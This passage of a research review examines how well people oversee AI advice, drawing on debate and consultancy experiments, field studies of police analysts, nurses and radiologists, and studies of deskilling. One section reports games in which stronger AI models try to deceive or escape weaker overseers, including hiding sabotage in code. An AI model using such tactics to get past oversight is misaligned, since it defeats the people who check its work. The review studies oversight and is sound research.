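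The consultancy results are detailed enough to calculate both rates. The consultant was wrong in 230 sessions, and the judge ended with the right answer in 86 of them, a catch rate of 37 percent. The consultant was right in 218 sessions, and the judge ended with the wrong answer in 35 of them, a wrongful override rate of 16 percent. The dermatology physicians had a similar catch rate, 34 percent. At the consultancy rates, a judge would be right more often by always accepting the consultant's answer if the consultant is right more than about 70 percent of the time. When a wrong consultant contradicted judges who had started with the right answer, about half changed their minds.

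Consultancy also left judges poorly calibrated. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's confidence and the result, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Someone who always claimed to be 50 percent sure would score 0.25, so after a consultancy an official would have learned more from the judges' answers by ignoring their stated confidence.

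The newest study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), used a much stronger AI, Claude Opus 4.5, to argue about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the early history of supersonic airliners. Each participant judged one session, and the researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic. Participants' accuracy rose from 41 to 58 percent after a debate and fell from 51 to 49 percent after a consultancy.

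Carro and colleagues conclude that debate is a viable path to human oversight, but their result is weaker than it looks. Their percentages imply that 92 people judged debates. With that many judges, the 95 percent confidence interval for final accuracy is roughly 47 to 67 percent, so they may have done no better than chance. They also started out 10 points less accurate than the consultancy group. If some of them guessed again after reading a debate they couldn't follow, their accuracy would have risen towards 50 percent anyway.

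| Study | AI | Evidence the judge could use | Without AI | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Verified quotations | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | Cited sources | 61–63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Arguments only | 51% (consultancy), 41% (debate) | 49% | 58% |

Debate did best in all three studies, but judges were most accurate in the study that gave them evidence they could trust, even though its AI was the weakest. The tasks differ too much to be sure that the evidence was the reason. Khan and colleagues also trained their judges and dropped about a third of them before the final test, whereas the other two studies used members of the public. Interpreters are trained and selected too, so the study by Khan and colleagues may be the better guide to them in this respect.

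Asking several judges separately also seems to help. In the first study, pooling up to six judges' verdicts on the same debate, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to between 95 and 98 percent. In the newest study, a weighted vote was right 65 percent of the time.

### An AI that is right three times out of four

All these consultancies are artificial in that the researchers told the AI to be wrong half the time. Officials are more likely to use systems that are usually right.

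In an early experiment with a more natural adviser, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found that people who chatted with an unreliable model did substantially better than either the model or the same people alone. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed those data and found that, on factual questions, people who talked to the model for more than one turn were less likely to be right. It offers a less impressive explanation for the original result, which is that participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. That requires no skill in judging advice, and the benefit would shrink as models learn the things that only people knew.

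Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could question a chatbot that they knew was right most of the time. It was right on three of each person's four questions. People were right 55 percent of the time on their own and 71 percent after talking to the chatbot, but they would have scored 75 percent by accepting all its answers.

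Participants gave the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions that the chatbot had got wrong, a catch rate of 38 percent. Their overall accuracy implies a wrongful override rate of about 18 percent, so the catch rate was about twice the override rate, and it needed to be three times. The 38 percent also overstates how many errors people caught themselves, because in 20 of the 72 cases the chatbot changed its answer during the conversation and argued for the right one. People drew contradictions out of the chatbot or pieced the answer together from what it told them in only 40 cases, or 21 percent of its errors. Recchia and colleagues expect that method to fail against a model that is consistently wrong or one that deceives competently.

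Half of the participants first read the chatbot's arguments for both answers, much like a one-round debate. When the chatbot was wrong, they were right more often than the other participants, but they were not significantly more accurate overall.

These people had only about seven minutes per question and nothing to check the chatbot against. In the second experiment, 106 paid freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. They saw GPT-4's reasoning and its answer, which was again right 75 percent of the time. Half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions for how to check the answer. Those with the suggestions were right 73 percent of the time, and those without them 74 percent.

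Researching the answers online also made people more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. If a person expects the AI to be right and then spends 20 minutes online, she will usually find something that agrees with it. An agency therefore can't assume that more time and a search engine will make an interpreter a good check on the AI, though a trained lawyer or surgeon would have known better than these freelancers where to look.

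### As the gap between AI and overseer grows

A single experiment shows how people do against one system, but an agency needs to know how they will do against the next version. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. In four games, a weaker AI model played the overseer and a stronger one tried to get past it.

The researchers rated the models with Elo scores, which chess players use to compare strength. If the two sides have scores *E*<sub>overseer</sub> and *E*<sub>AI</sub> in a game, the overseer's chance of winning is

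1 / (1 + 10^((*E*<sub>AI</sub> − *E*<sub>overseer</sub>)/400))

so a side that is 400 points weaker wins about one game in 11. A model's score in a particular game need not match its general ability, and the researchers fitted a curve relating the two. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the AI were 400 points ahead in general ability. Their estimates allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still, and every step has to succeed.

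| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the debater with the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the secret killer in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot sabotage hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

These rates fall further as the gap widens. Debate's 51.7 percent is the highest success rate of the four games, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes, but the ranking is misleading. That rate is hardly better than guessing, because a judge who picks a debater at random is right half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games.

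More encouragingly, the results differed between the games. In debate, more skilled judges did better, while more capable debaters gained no advantage. In the code game, more capable models gained more as saboteurs than as inspectors. An agency may therefore be able to choose a form of oversight that favours the overseer.

Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their games are simplified and that the models deceived only because they were instructed to. Much of the advice officials receive comes from systems that aren't trying to deceive anyone, so the 10 percent figure doesn't estimate how often an interpreter would catch an honest mistake. The direction of the trend probably does apply to interpreters. An interpreter's own abilities change little from year to year, so the gap between her and the AI widens with each new model unless she has help. If that help comes from a weaker AI that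 she trusts, the reliability of her judgement is limited by how good her reasons are for trusting it.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

The gap could also narrow if experts can learn what a superhuman system knows. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* with AlphaZero, a program that became much stronger at chess than any person by playing against itself. AlphaZero is the only system in these experiments whose output was clearly superhuman on the task.

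The researchers looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal calculations that corresponded to plans over several moves. They kept the patterns that appeared in AlphaZero's games but not in human games, and that another AI could learn from examples. They then found chess positions that illustrated each pattern. Chess players are used to learning from puzzles, so nobody had to put the patterns into words.

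Four of the world's best grandmasters took part. Each first solved a set of puzzles, then studied them with AlphaZero's chosen moves and some of its calculations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same ideas. Each player saw 36 or 48 puzzles in all, with four puzzles per idea at each stage.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 42 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 25 |
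| 3 | 25% | 42% | 16 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6 |

All four grandmasters improved, which suggests that the best human experts can learn at least some superhuman knowledge. In one of the puzzles, AlphaZero provoked a small weakness in the opponent's pawns because it would make a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. The grandmaster had chosen a more natural move, but understood AlphaZero's after studying the calculations.

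However, the study was small. The percentages are consistent with tests of 12 puzzles for three of the players and 16 for the fourth, which would mean that together they improved from 13 right out of 52 to 24. The fourth player solved only one more puzzle after the training. The study had no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's solutions, and the later puzzles may have been easier. Some of AlphaZero's ideas also failed to transfer to the players. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move for one idea before the training but missed it afterwards, and players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but played another.

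"Right" here means only that the player chose AlphaZero's move, so the study measured how well people learned to agree with the system. It did not test whether they could tell when AlphaZero was wrong, which an interpreter would need to do. The training could still help an interpreter, because someone who understands why a strange-looking plan works is less likely to reject it and better able to explain it. But most agencies don't have anyone as expert in their field as Vladimir Kramnik, one of the four players, is in chess, and few subjects can be broken down into puzzles with a known best move.

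### When the judge has to persuade someone else

All of these experiments end with the judge's verdict. An interpreter still has to convince an official, and this may undo much of what debate achieves. Debate works by letting the judge hear both sides. If the interpreter judges a debate and then tells the official only which side won, he hears only one side. He is then judging a consultancy in which the interpreter is the consultant. She may be sincere, but she can't produce evidence that she never saw.

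No published experiment appears to have tested the full chain, in which an AI advises an interpreter who must then persuade an official. The closest is a study by Carro and colleagues, in which groups of two to four people read the same debate, judged it, discussed it for up to 10 minutes and judged again. Their accuracy was 63 percent before the discussion and 62 percent after, so those who were right did not, on balance, persuade those who were wrong. But everyone in the group had read the debate, while an official usually hears only the interpreter's account.

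The same study put panels of three AI judges through a similar discussion. When all three were copies of one model, a judge who was alone in being right changed its verdict 26 percent of the time, and one who was alone in being wrong did so 18 percent of the time. With a mixture of models the figures were roughly reversed, though in panels this small the reversal could be due to chance. Whether people do the same is worth testing, because an interpreter who doubts the AI may be the only doubter among colleagues who have all consulted it.

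The experiments also suggest what the interpreter should pass on. Human judges of debates were fairly good at knowing how confident to be. In the story experiment, they were at least 75 percent confident in about two thirds of their judgements, and 94 percent of those were right, which means that only about 77 percent of the rest were. An official who hears only the verdict can't tell which group it belongs to. The evidence may also be worth passing on. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges were more accurate when given verified quotations alone than when given quotations and arguments, because the arguments helped the side that was wrong. When an answer comes with a check that anyone can run, such as a computer-checked proof, the official depends much less on the interpreter's ability to persuade.

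A researcher could test the full chain with the existing materials. One person, the interpreter, would judge a debate about a story and then have two minutes on the telephone to advise a second person, the official, who has read neither the story nor the debate and makes the final choice. Comparing the official's accuracy with that of people who read the debate themselves would show how much accuracy is lost over the telephone. Giving some interpreters a bonus whenever the official follows their advice, and others a bonus only when the official chooses correctly, would show how much of the loss comes from the interpreters' incentives.

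## Field studies of people whose job is to explain AI output

In some organisations, researchers have watched the full chain at work through ethnographies, spending months beside people as they did their jobs. These studies can show how an interpreter's work changes over time when no experimenter sets the rules, but they can't measure how often errors were caught, because nobody at these sites had the correct answers to check against.

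The most detailed field study, *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (Waardenburg, 2021), describes 31 months with "intelligence officers" in the Dutch police who explained crime predictions to police managers in a large city. Waardenburg conducted the study with Marleen Huysman and Anastasia Sergeeva, and it also appeared as a journal article, *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*.

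Between October 2016 and April 2019, Waardenburg observed the officers for 565 hours, attended 47 management meetings and 123 briefings, and conducted 33 formal interviews. The department had about 15 staff. She did some of their work and eventually helped train newcomers, which let her see things the officers kept from their managers but may also have led her to adopt the officers' point of view.

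### The Crime Anticipation System

The police's own data scientists built the Crime Anticipation System, or CAS, to help managers decide where and when to send patrols. It divides the country into 125-metre squares and estimates the chance of crimes such as burglary, robbery and car theft in each.

To train CAS, the data scientists used three years of records to describe every square at two-week intervals with 47 variables. Twenty-eight concerned crime, such as the time since the last burglary, and 19 concerned the population, such as average age and house price. They left out data on individuals to prevent profiling. CAS then learned how the variables related to whether a crime happened in the following two weeks.

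The method, logistic regression, gives each variable a weight and adds up the results. If *p* is the probability of a crime and *x*₁ to *x*₄₇ are the variables, then

log[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = *β*₀ + *β*₁*x*₁ + … + *β*₄₇*x*₄₇

where the *β*s are the weights. Each week CAS produced a map on which squares above a certain probability appeared in colour, for each four-hour period of the week.

The data scientists worked in a different building and rarely spoke to police managers, who found CAS too complex. After a trial in five cities in 2015, evaluators from the police academy proposed that intelligence officers act as intermediaries. The officers would update the predictions, add information and explain why a crime was likely. Until then, they had been low-status back-office staff who looked things up in databases for colleagues. The data scientists assumed that the officers could explain the predictions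 without knowing how CAS produced them.

### From copying predictions to selecting them

Waardenburg divides what followed into three stages, which she calls messenger, interpreter and curator. As messengers, the officers simply copied the predictions from the map into a Word document. To do this, they chose a time slot from a menu 168 times a week, once for each of four types of crime in each of the 42 four-hour periods. An officer Waardenburg calls Eva assumed the managers knew what the predictions were based on, but they did not, and they found the lists too long and vague to use.

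In the interpreter stage, the officers tried to understand both CAS and police work. They asked the data scientists for a tool that would show the reasons for each prediction. One officer, Wendy, said that even the top three reasons would help. Another, Fred, explained that the best response depended on the reason. If a square turned red because of many past crimes, a patrol might deter the next one, but if it was because the residents were wealthy, it would be better to warn them and get them to improve their locks.

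The data scientists sent a list of the variables, but it didn't show which ones had mattered for a given square. They said the calculations were probably beyond human reasoning. Waardenburg largely accepts this and describes the boundary between the officers and the algorithm as impassable, which seems too strong for this type of model. In a logistic regression, a variable's contribution is its weight multiplied by its value, so software could have listed the three variables that did most to raise a square above the average. Such a list can mislead when variables overlap, and it doesn't identify causes, but it is roughly what Wendy wanted. The obstacle seems to have been at least as much organisational as mathematical.

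The officers searched the police records instead and found what looked like errors. CAS often predicted morning burglaries. When residents come home to find a break-in, the police report gives a range of times, such as 8:00 to 18:00, and the officers concluded that CAS used only the start of the range. If break-ins were spread evenly over those ten hours, 40 percent would happen before noon, but CAS would count all of them as morning burglaries. When the officers suggested another method, the data scientists replied that theirs was the only scientifically proven one. An officer also reported that CAS was predicting car burglaries where cars were not allowed, but a data scientist insisted that it was a parking area. Even if the errors were real, the officers had no way to get them fixed.

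The officers had more success with the managers, who wanted short, concrete advice, preferably with suspects' names. The officers cut the weekly list from about 28 time slots to 5 and from about 56 locations to 2, so 96 percent of the predicted locations never reached the managers.

Some of the officers' reasons for dropping predictions were doubtful. They removed burglary predictions for areas with no burglaries the week before, although CAS already took recent burglaries into account. *Hotspots and Blind Spots* (Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2018) describes a day when two officers chose two new hotspots over two familiar ones because they thought patrols would get bored with the same places. The officers also searched the databases for possible suspects to add to the predictions, which brought back the personal data that the data scientists had left out to prevent profiling.

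The managers liked the new format and gave the officers about 20 minutes at the start of management meetings. The station also won a national award for the largest fall in burglaries, 47 percent in a year, and the managers gave much of the credit to the algorithm. Waardenburg points out that criminals may have been moving to cybercrime. Luck probably also contributed, since the fall was the largest of any station in the country.

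### When the officers replaced the algorithm

In the curator stage, the officers largely stopped using the predictions. The head of their department told them human intelligence was by definition smarter than an algorithm. They had the local IT desk build an Excel-based tool for storing and analysing police reports. The tool calculated crime times from the whole reported range. It made no predictions, but the officers could see how it reached its figures, and they based their recommendations on those figures. Wendy said they would identify a problem themselves and then check whether CAS's predictions matched. Used like this, CAS could make the officers more confident but was unlikely to change their minds.

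The managers never noticed this. They looked at their phones during the explanations in meetings and then usually followed the advice. The head of intelligence thought the officers should not bother managers with which tools they had used. Eventually the advice shrank to a single slide that gave no source. One slide, for example, recommended testing drivers for alcohol and drugs on weekend nights. The managers still described their decisions as based on burglary predictions, and one said that CAS gave direction to police work.

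Nobody knows whether the officers' judgement was better than the algorithm's. The officers' method for calculating times looks like an improvement, but their rule about the previous week's burglaries seems to be a mistake. The police could have tested this by storing both sets of recommendations and choosing at random which to follow each week. Counting crimes in the recommended places wouldn't be enough, because a burglary that a patrol prevents looks the same as a false prediction.

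The officers' motives are also unclear. They gained what Wendy called a seat at the table, and they may have hidden their methods to make themselves indispensable, as in Aghion and Tirole's theory. But they seem to have sincerely trusted their own figures more, and the managers had asked them to leave out the details.

A study of one department can't establish how common this is. But at regional and national gatherings, Waardenburg heard intelligence officers from other stations also talk about the need to replace the predictions, so it was probably not unique to that department.

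### Why colleagues trusted the algorithm more

While the intelligence officers were losing faith in CAS, the police officers they advised were gaining it. One police officer, Michael, had heard how many variables CAS used and concluded that the machine "must really be a monster". Another, Harry, doubted that anyone could predict a burglar's behaviour, but decided that people who understood the system must have thought about it.

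At a briefing in June 2018, an intelligence officer showed a slide with a CAS prediction of public nuisance and a suspect she had found in the police databases. Several police officers objected that the man was a much more serious criminal and it was ridiculous to watch him for nuisance. The commander overruled them, saying that the intelligence department must have had a reason. CAS contained no data on individuals, so it could not have named the suspect, but the slide made him look like part of its output.

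Managers took over drawing up the patrols' to-do lists from neighbourhood officers, with the intelligence officers as their main source. Harry approved because he thought a neighbourhood officer was subjective and had his own agenda, while data might suggest something different. In practice, the patrols were increasingly following the judgement of a back-office colleague instead of one who knew the streets.

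People at the station seem to have trusted their colleagues' judgement too readily because they thought it came from a machine, which differs from ordinary automation bias. A survey of the managers would probably have recorded a successful use of AI, and only someone sitting with the intelligence officers could have found out otherwise.

### Nurses who relay sepsis alerts

Like the nurse in the sepsis example, rapid response nurses at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina relay alerts from a system called Sepsis Watch to doctors in the emergency department. According to *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (2020), the system's developers used data from 42,000 hospital stays. Every hour, the system uses information such as vital signs, laboratory results and medical history to estimate each patient's chance of developing sepsis within the next four hours.

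Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied the introduction of Duke's Sepsis Watch system in Data & Society's *Repairing Innovation* (2020). The system disrupted the hospital's routines and hierarchy, partly because nurses now had to tell doctors which patients to worry about. The nurses did most of the work to repair this disruption. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*, a talk with members of the Duke team, describes how the nurses used their knowledge of staff schedules, gauged doctors' moods and drew on their own clinical expertise. Elish and Watkins argue that hospitals often overlook and undervalue this work, although the system depends on it.

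Like the Dutch officers, the nurses couldn't explain the predictions. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, a magazine article, reports that some doctors reacted to the alerts with indifference or suspicion. When they asked why the system had flagged a patient, the nurse Dina Sarro had no good answer. But the doctors knew the warning came from an algorithm and could examine the patient themselves, so a nurse at Duke would have found it harder than a Dutch officer to present her own opinion as the system's.

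Tact can also weaken oversight. A nurse who knows how to get a doctor to accept a correct alert can probably get the doctor to accept a false one. To test this, a hospital would have to compare how often doctors act on false alerts passed on by the most persuasive nurses and by the others.

Elish was also close to the team she studied: she describes her research as part of an ongoing collaboration with the Duke team (Elish, 2018), and she and Sarro co-wrote the team's own account, *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020). This closeness gave her access, but it may have made her more sympathetic to the project. She reports about 20 hours of interviews and 15 of observation, far less fieldwork than in Waardenburg's study.

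### What sepsis alerts achieved

The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which developed Sepsis Watch, reports that Duke has doubled its compliance with a three-hour treatment standard since the system launched in November 2018. The standard is part of SEP-1, a national set of measures that includes giving antibiotics within three hours. The increase suggests that the alerts, or something else that changed at the same time, affected what doctors did. It is weak evidence that more patients survived, because a systematic review described in CIDRAP's *Study finds no link between CMS sepsis bundle, fewer deaths* (2025) found no evidence that complying with SEP-1 reduces deaths.

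Some published figures for Sepsis Watch are also misleading. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* (2025) presents compliance rates of 62 percent for antibiotics and 90 percent for blood cultures as improvements, but both date from before the launch. Its more useful figures come from the six-month pilot, when on an average day 14 patients met the criteria for sepsis and 7 were at high risk, or at most about one patient an hour. The nurses could probably give each alert more thought than a breast radiologist with a hundred scans to read could give each scan.

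There is better evidence on deaths for a different sepsis model, introduced in two other emergency departments. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (2024) found that in-hospital deaths from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points and compliance with the treatment standard rose by 5 points. Nurses reported telling the doctor their concern in about 55 percent of cases, and those patients received antibiotics sooner. This fits the idea that the nurse's message matters, but nurses may have been more likely to speak up about patients who looked very ill, whom doctors would have treated quickly anyway. The study compared deaths before and after the model was introduced, so other changes in care could explain part of the fall.

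### Why some radiologists examined AI results and others dismissed them

Radiologists are interpreters too, since they write the report that a treating doctor acts on. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) spent more than 500 hours over ten months observing 40 radiologists in three departments of a US teaching hospital. Each department had an AI tool that had good published results but gave no reasons for its answers. The radiologists had to form their own opinion before looking at the AI's, and in most cases the two differed.

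In lung imaging, the AI circled possible nodules, small spots that may be cancer. When it marked something unexpected, the radiologists zoomed in, changed the contrast, scrolled through neighbouring images and looked at older scans. Lebovitz and colleagues call these "AI interrogation practices". One radiologist checked three nodules that the AI had marked and he hadn't, accepted two and rejected the third. Another was so used to the tool that when it failed to load, she put the case aside and tried to get the AI results. She reluctantly finished without them.

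The breast radiologists mostly dismissed their tool after a quick look. They each read more than 100 patients' scans a day, with less than three minutes for each, and the AI kept marking old scars and other harmless tissue. They did not think working out why was worth the time.

The third tool used hand X-rays to estimate children's bone age, which doctors consider when deciding whether to give growth hormone. The radiologists compared the X-ray with a textbook that had one standard picture for each year of age, while the AI gave answers such as 11 years and 8 months. In one case, a radiologist judged a child to be between 8 and 9, and the AI's estimate was nearly 10. She checked the X-ray and textbook again, found nothing new and kept her answer. Some of these disagreements may not have mattered, because in published tests the tool agreed with radiologists more than 95 percent of the time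 on whether a child's bone age was normal.

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three reasons for the difference between the departments: whether the AI helped with something the radiologists were unsure about, how much time they had, and how much other evidence they could examine. All three are plausible, but three departments are too few to separate their effects. A hospital could test the effect of time by giving a random half of its breast radiologists fewer scans per day and recording how often each group investigates the AI's marks.

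The study also shows that forming an opinion before seeing the AI's result doesn't determine how much the AI will influence the final decision. Everyone did this, but the lung radiologists regularly changed their minds and the others rarely did.

The lung radiologists did not necessarily use AI better than the breast radiologists. Examining the AI's results made them more confident, but in Recchia and colleagues' experiment, online research made people more confident in wrong answers too. The breast radiologists may have been right to ignore many of the marks. In one case, a radiologist called a patient back because of a spot the AI hadn't marked, and a colleague later judged it harmless. The AI may have been right, but the hospital didn't have the long-term results needed to know.

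### What differed between the sites

| | Who had authority | Time | Access to the AI's reasons | Feedback on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch police | Managers decided, but usually followed the officers | Weekly advice | A list of variables without their weights | Crime figures, which patrols could affect |
| Sepsis Watch | Doctors decided after hearing from nurses | Hours | None that nurses could pass on | The patient's progress, which treatment could affect |
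| Radiology departments | Radiologists made the diagnosis and other doctors treated the patient | Under 3 minutes per patient in breast imaging | None | Incomplete |

None of the interpreters at these sites knew the AI's reasons, so that alone can't explain why they behaved so differently. The lung radiologists had plenty of their own evidence to compare with the AI's answer, while the bone-age radiologists had only one X-ray and a textbook. The Dutch officers had plenty of evidence in their databases, but their managers didn't ask where the advice came from. Doctors at Duke did ask, and although the nurses couldn't answer, the questions kept the algorithm's part in the advice visible.

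An agency could therefore require interpreters to label which parts of each recommendation came from the AI and which they added, and to list the AI predictions they left out. Intelligence analysts already work under standards for describing their sources. Managers might not read the labels, but an auditor could at least use them to discover that the interpreter had stopped using the system.

CAS was a simple model and may have been no more accurate than the officers, so they may have done little harm by replacing its output with their own judgment. An interpreter who quietly replaced superhuman output would do more harm, because the official would get the interpreter's accuracy while believing he was getting the machine's.

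A language model would have given Wendy the reasons she asked for, in as much detail as she liked. But those might not have been the real reasons for the prediction, and judges in the consultancy experiments often accepted a well-argued wrong answer. An officer using a language model might keep passing on its predictions because she could explain them, whether or not they were right.

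## Evidence on whether interpreters lose their skills

The interpreters in these field studies could question an AI's output because they knew their subject independently of it. They might lose that knowledge after years of working with a machine. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained how this could happen to operators in automated industrial plants. Engineers automate the tasks they can specify and leave operators the rest, which tend to be rare and difficult, along with taking over when the machine fails. Operators need practice to handle these cases well, but the machine now does the routine work that used to provide it.

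A practised operator adjusts a process with a few small changes, and the output settles at its new level. An operator who has spent months watching a screen overshoots, corrects and overshoots again, and can't tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from his own clumsiness. He also usually takes over after something has gone wrong. Bainbridge therefore thought that the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on training, since their operators would have the least practice.

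The argument that interpreters lose their skills covers three possible losses. An interpreter may get worse at doing the task alone. She may get worse at noticing that the AI's answer is wrong, which would lower her catch rate. And a trainee who starts with AI may never learn to do either. The first two losses don't have to occur together, since someone who has forgotten long division can still see that 400 divided by 8 isn't 5,000. Most researchers have measured only how well people do the task alone.

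### Colonoscopies without AI in Poland

The best-known medical evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

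In late 2021, four Polish centres installed software that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies. For a randomised trial, the software was switched on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did about half of their examinations without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared unaided examinations from roughly the three months before installation and the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 examinations after installation. All 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their average experience was 27.6 years.

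Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648). The drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) was about a fifth of the original rate. Adjusting for patients' age and sex made almost no difference.

The study's weakness is its before-and-after design. No group of doctors went without AI throughout, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, a few weeks after the software arrived, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London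 suggests that the extra work may have left doctors tired or rushed. But these figures leave out the screening examinations doctors had stopped doing, so their total workload may have changed much less. A change in the kind of patient seems a more likely problem than workload.

The examinations with AI also suggest that the mix of patients had changed. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, compared with 28.4 percent before they had any AI, although 20 randomised trials had found that such software raises the rate by about 8 points. The drop could be due to chance. If it is real, either the doctors' skills declined in three months by more than the AI could offset, or the new patients had fewer adenomas.

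The fall was also uneven. The five female endoscopists' rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, so the five women account for about two thirds of the decline. Rates also fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

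Osmani also doubts that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. They might have got used to the AI's marks and searched less carefully on the days without them. A missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient either way, but a habit should be easier to reverse than a lost skill. The doctors still found about 6 advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per 100 examinations, so they may mainly have missed less serious growths.

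### Later colonoscopy studies

*Augmentation or erosion?*, the review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no direct evidence of deskilling in clinicians apart from the Polish study. Two other colonoscopy studies tested for deskilling and found none.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, and without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,712 matched patients over three years at a single Japanese centre that had put AI in half of its examination rooms.

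| Study | Endoscopists | When they worked without AI | Unaided detection before AI | Unaided detection afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced | On days between AI days | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 6 experienced | After the AI was gone | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 7 inexperienced | After the AI was gone | 31.9% | 36.3% |
| Okumura and colleagues | 53 | In rooms without AI | – | No decline |

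Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary, appearing while doctors alternate between working with and without AI and fading once the AI is gone. Yuichi Mori worked on both their study and the Polish one. The Japanese doctors also alternated, but their unaided detection did not decline, and it improved among those who already had high detection rates.

The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. The Norwegian study excluded polyps under 5 millimetres, and the Polish doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before. If doctors who get used to AI mainly overlook very small growths, both results could be right.

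Neither of the later studies rules out a moderate loss. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of about 5 points, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. Doctors also learn over time, which could hide some deskilling. In the inexperienced group, an average of 17 months separated the first phase from the last, and three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The evidence for deskilling in colonoscopy is weak. Budzyń and his co-authors seem to accept this, as they called their study hypothesis-generating in reply to letters about it.

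### Better screening with AI in Sweden

People's results with AI can improve whether or not they become less skilled at working without it. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either ordinary breast cancer screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or screening with AI. The AI decided whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and marked suspicious areas.

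Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Screening with AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent for ordinary screening, and both gave the all-clear to the same share of healthy women. Interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds, numbered 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be due to chance, but the results show that AI screening was not substantially worse by this measure. The radiologists also had 44 percent less reading, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

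This evidence is much stronger than that from the colonoscopy studies, but it doesn't show whether the radiologists lost skill, because the published outcomes don't include how well they read mammograms without AI after working with it. They could have become worse at this while the screening programme improved, since the women benefited from the combined work of radiologist and AI. A hospital could check by having its radiologists read a new set of archived mammograms with known outcomes each year, without AI.

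Deskilling could also make AI look better in trials than it is. Budzyń and colleagues point out that if working with AI makes doctors less careful without it, the comparison group in a trial will do worse than doctors who have never used AI. In Poland, AI seemed to raise detection from 22.4 to 25.3 percent, but both figures were below the rate before AI was introduced. Deskilling could also have weakened the comparison group in Sweden if the same radiologists read mammograms for both groups, though it is unlikely to explain both a gain of nearly 7 points and a large reduction in work.

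### What airline pilots forget

Aviation has the longest record, because pilots have worked with autopilots for decades and researchers can test them safely in simulators. In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly by instruments, then retested them after four months without flying. The pilots' hand-eye skills, such as scanning the instruments and moving the controls, had lasted well, but their cognitive skills, such as remembering procedures, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations, had deteriorated significantly.

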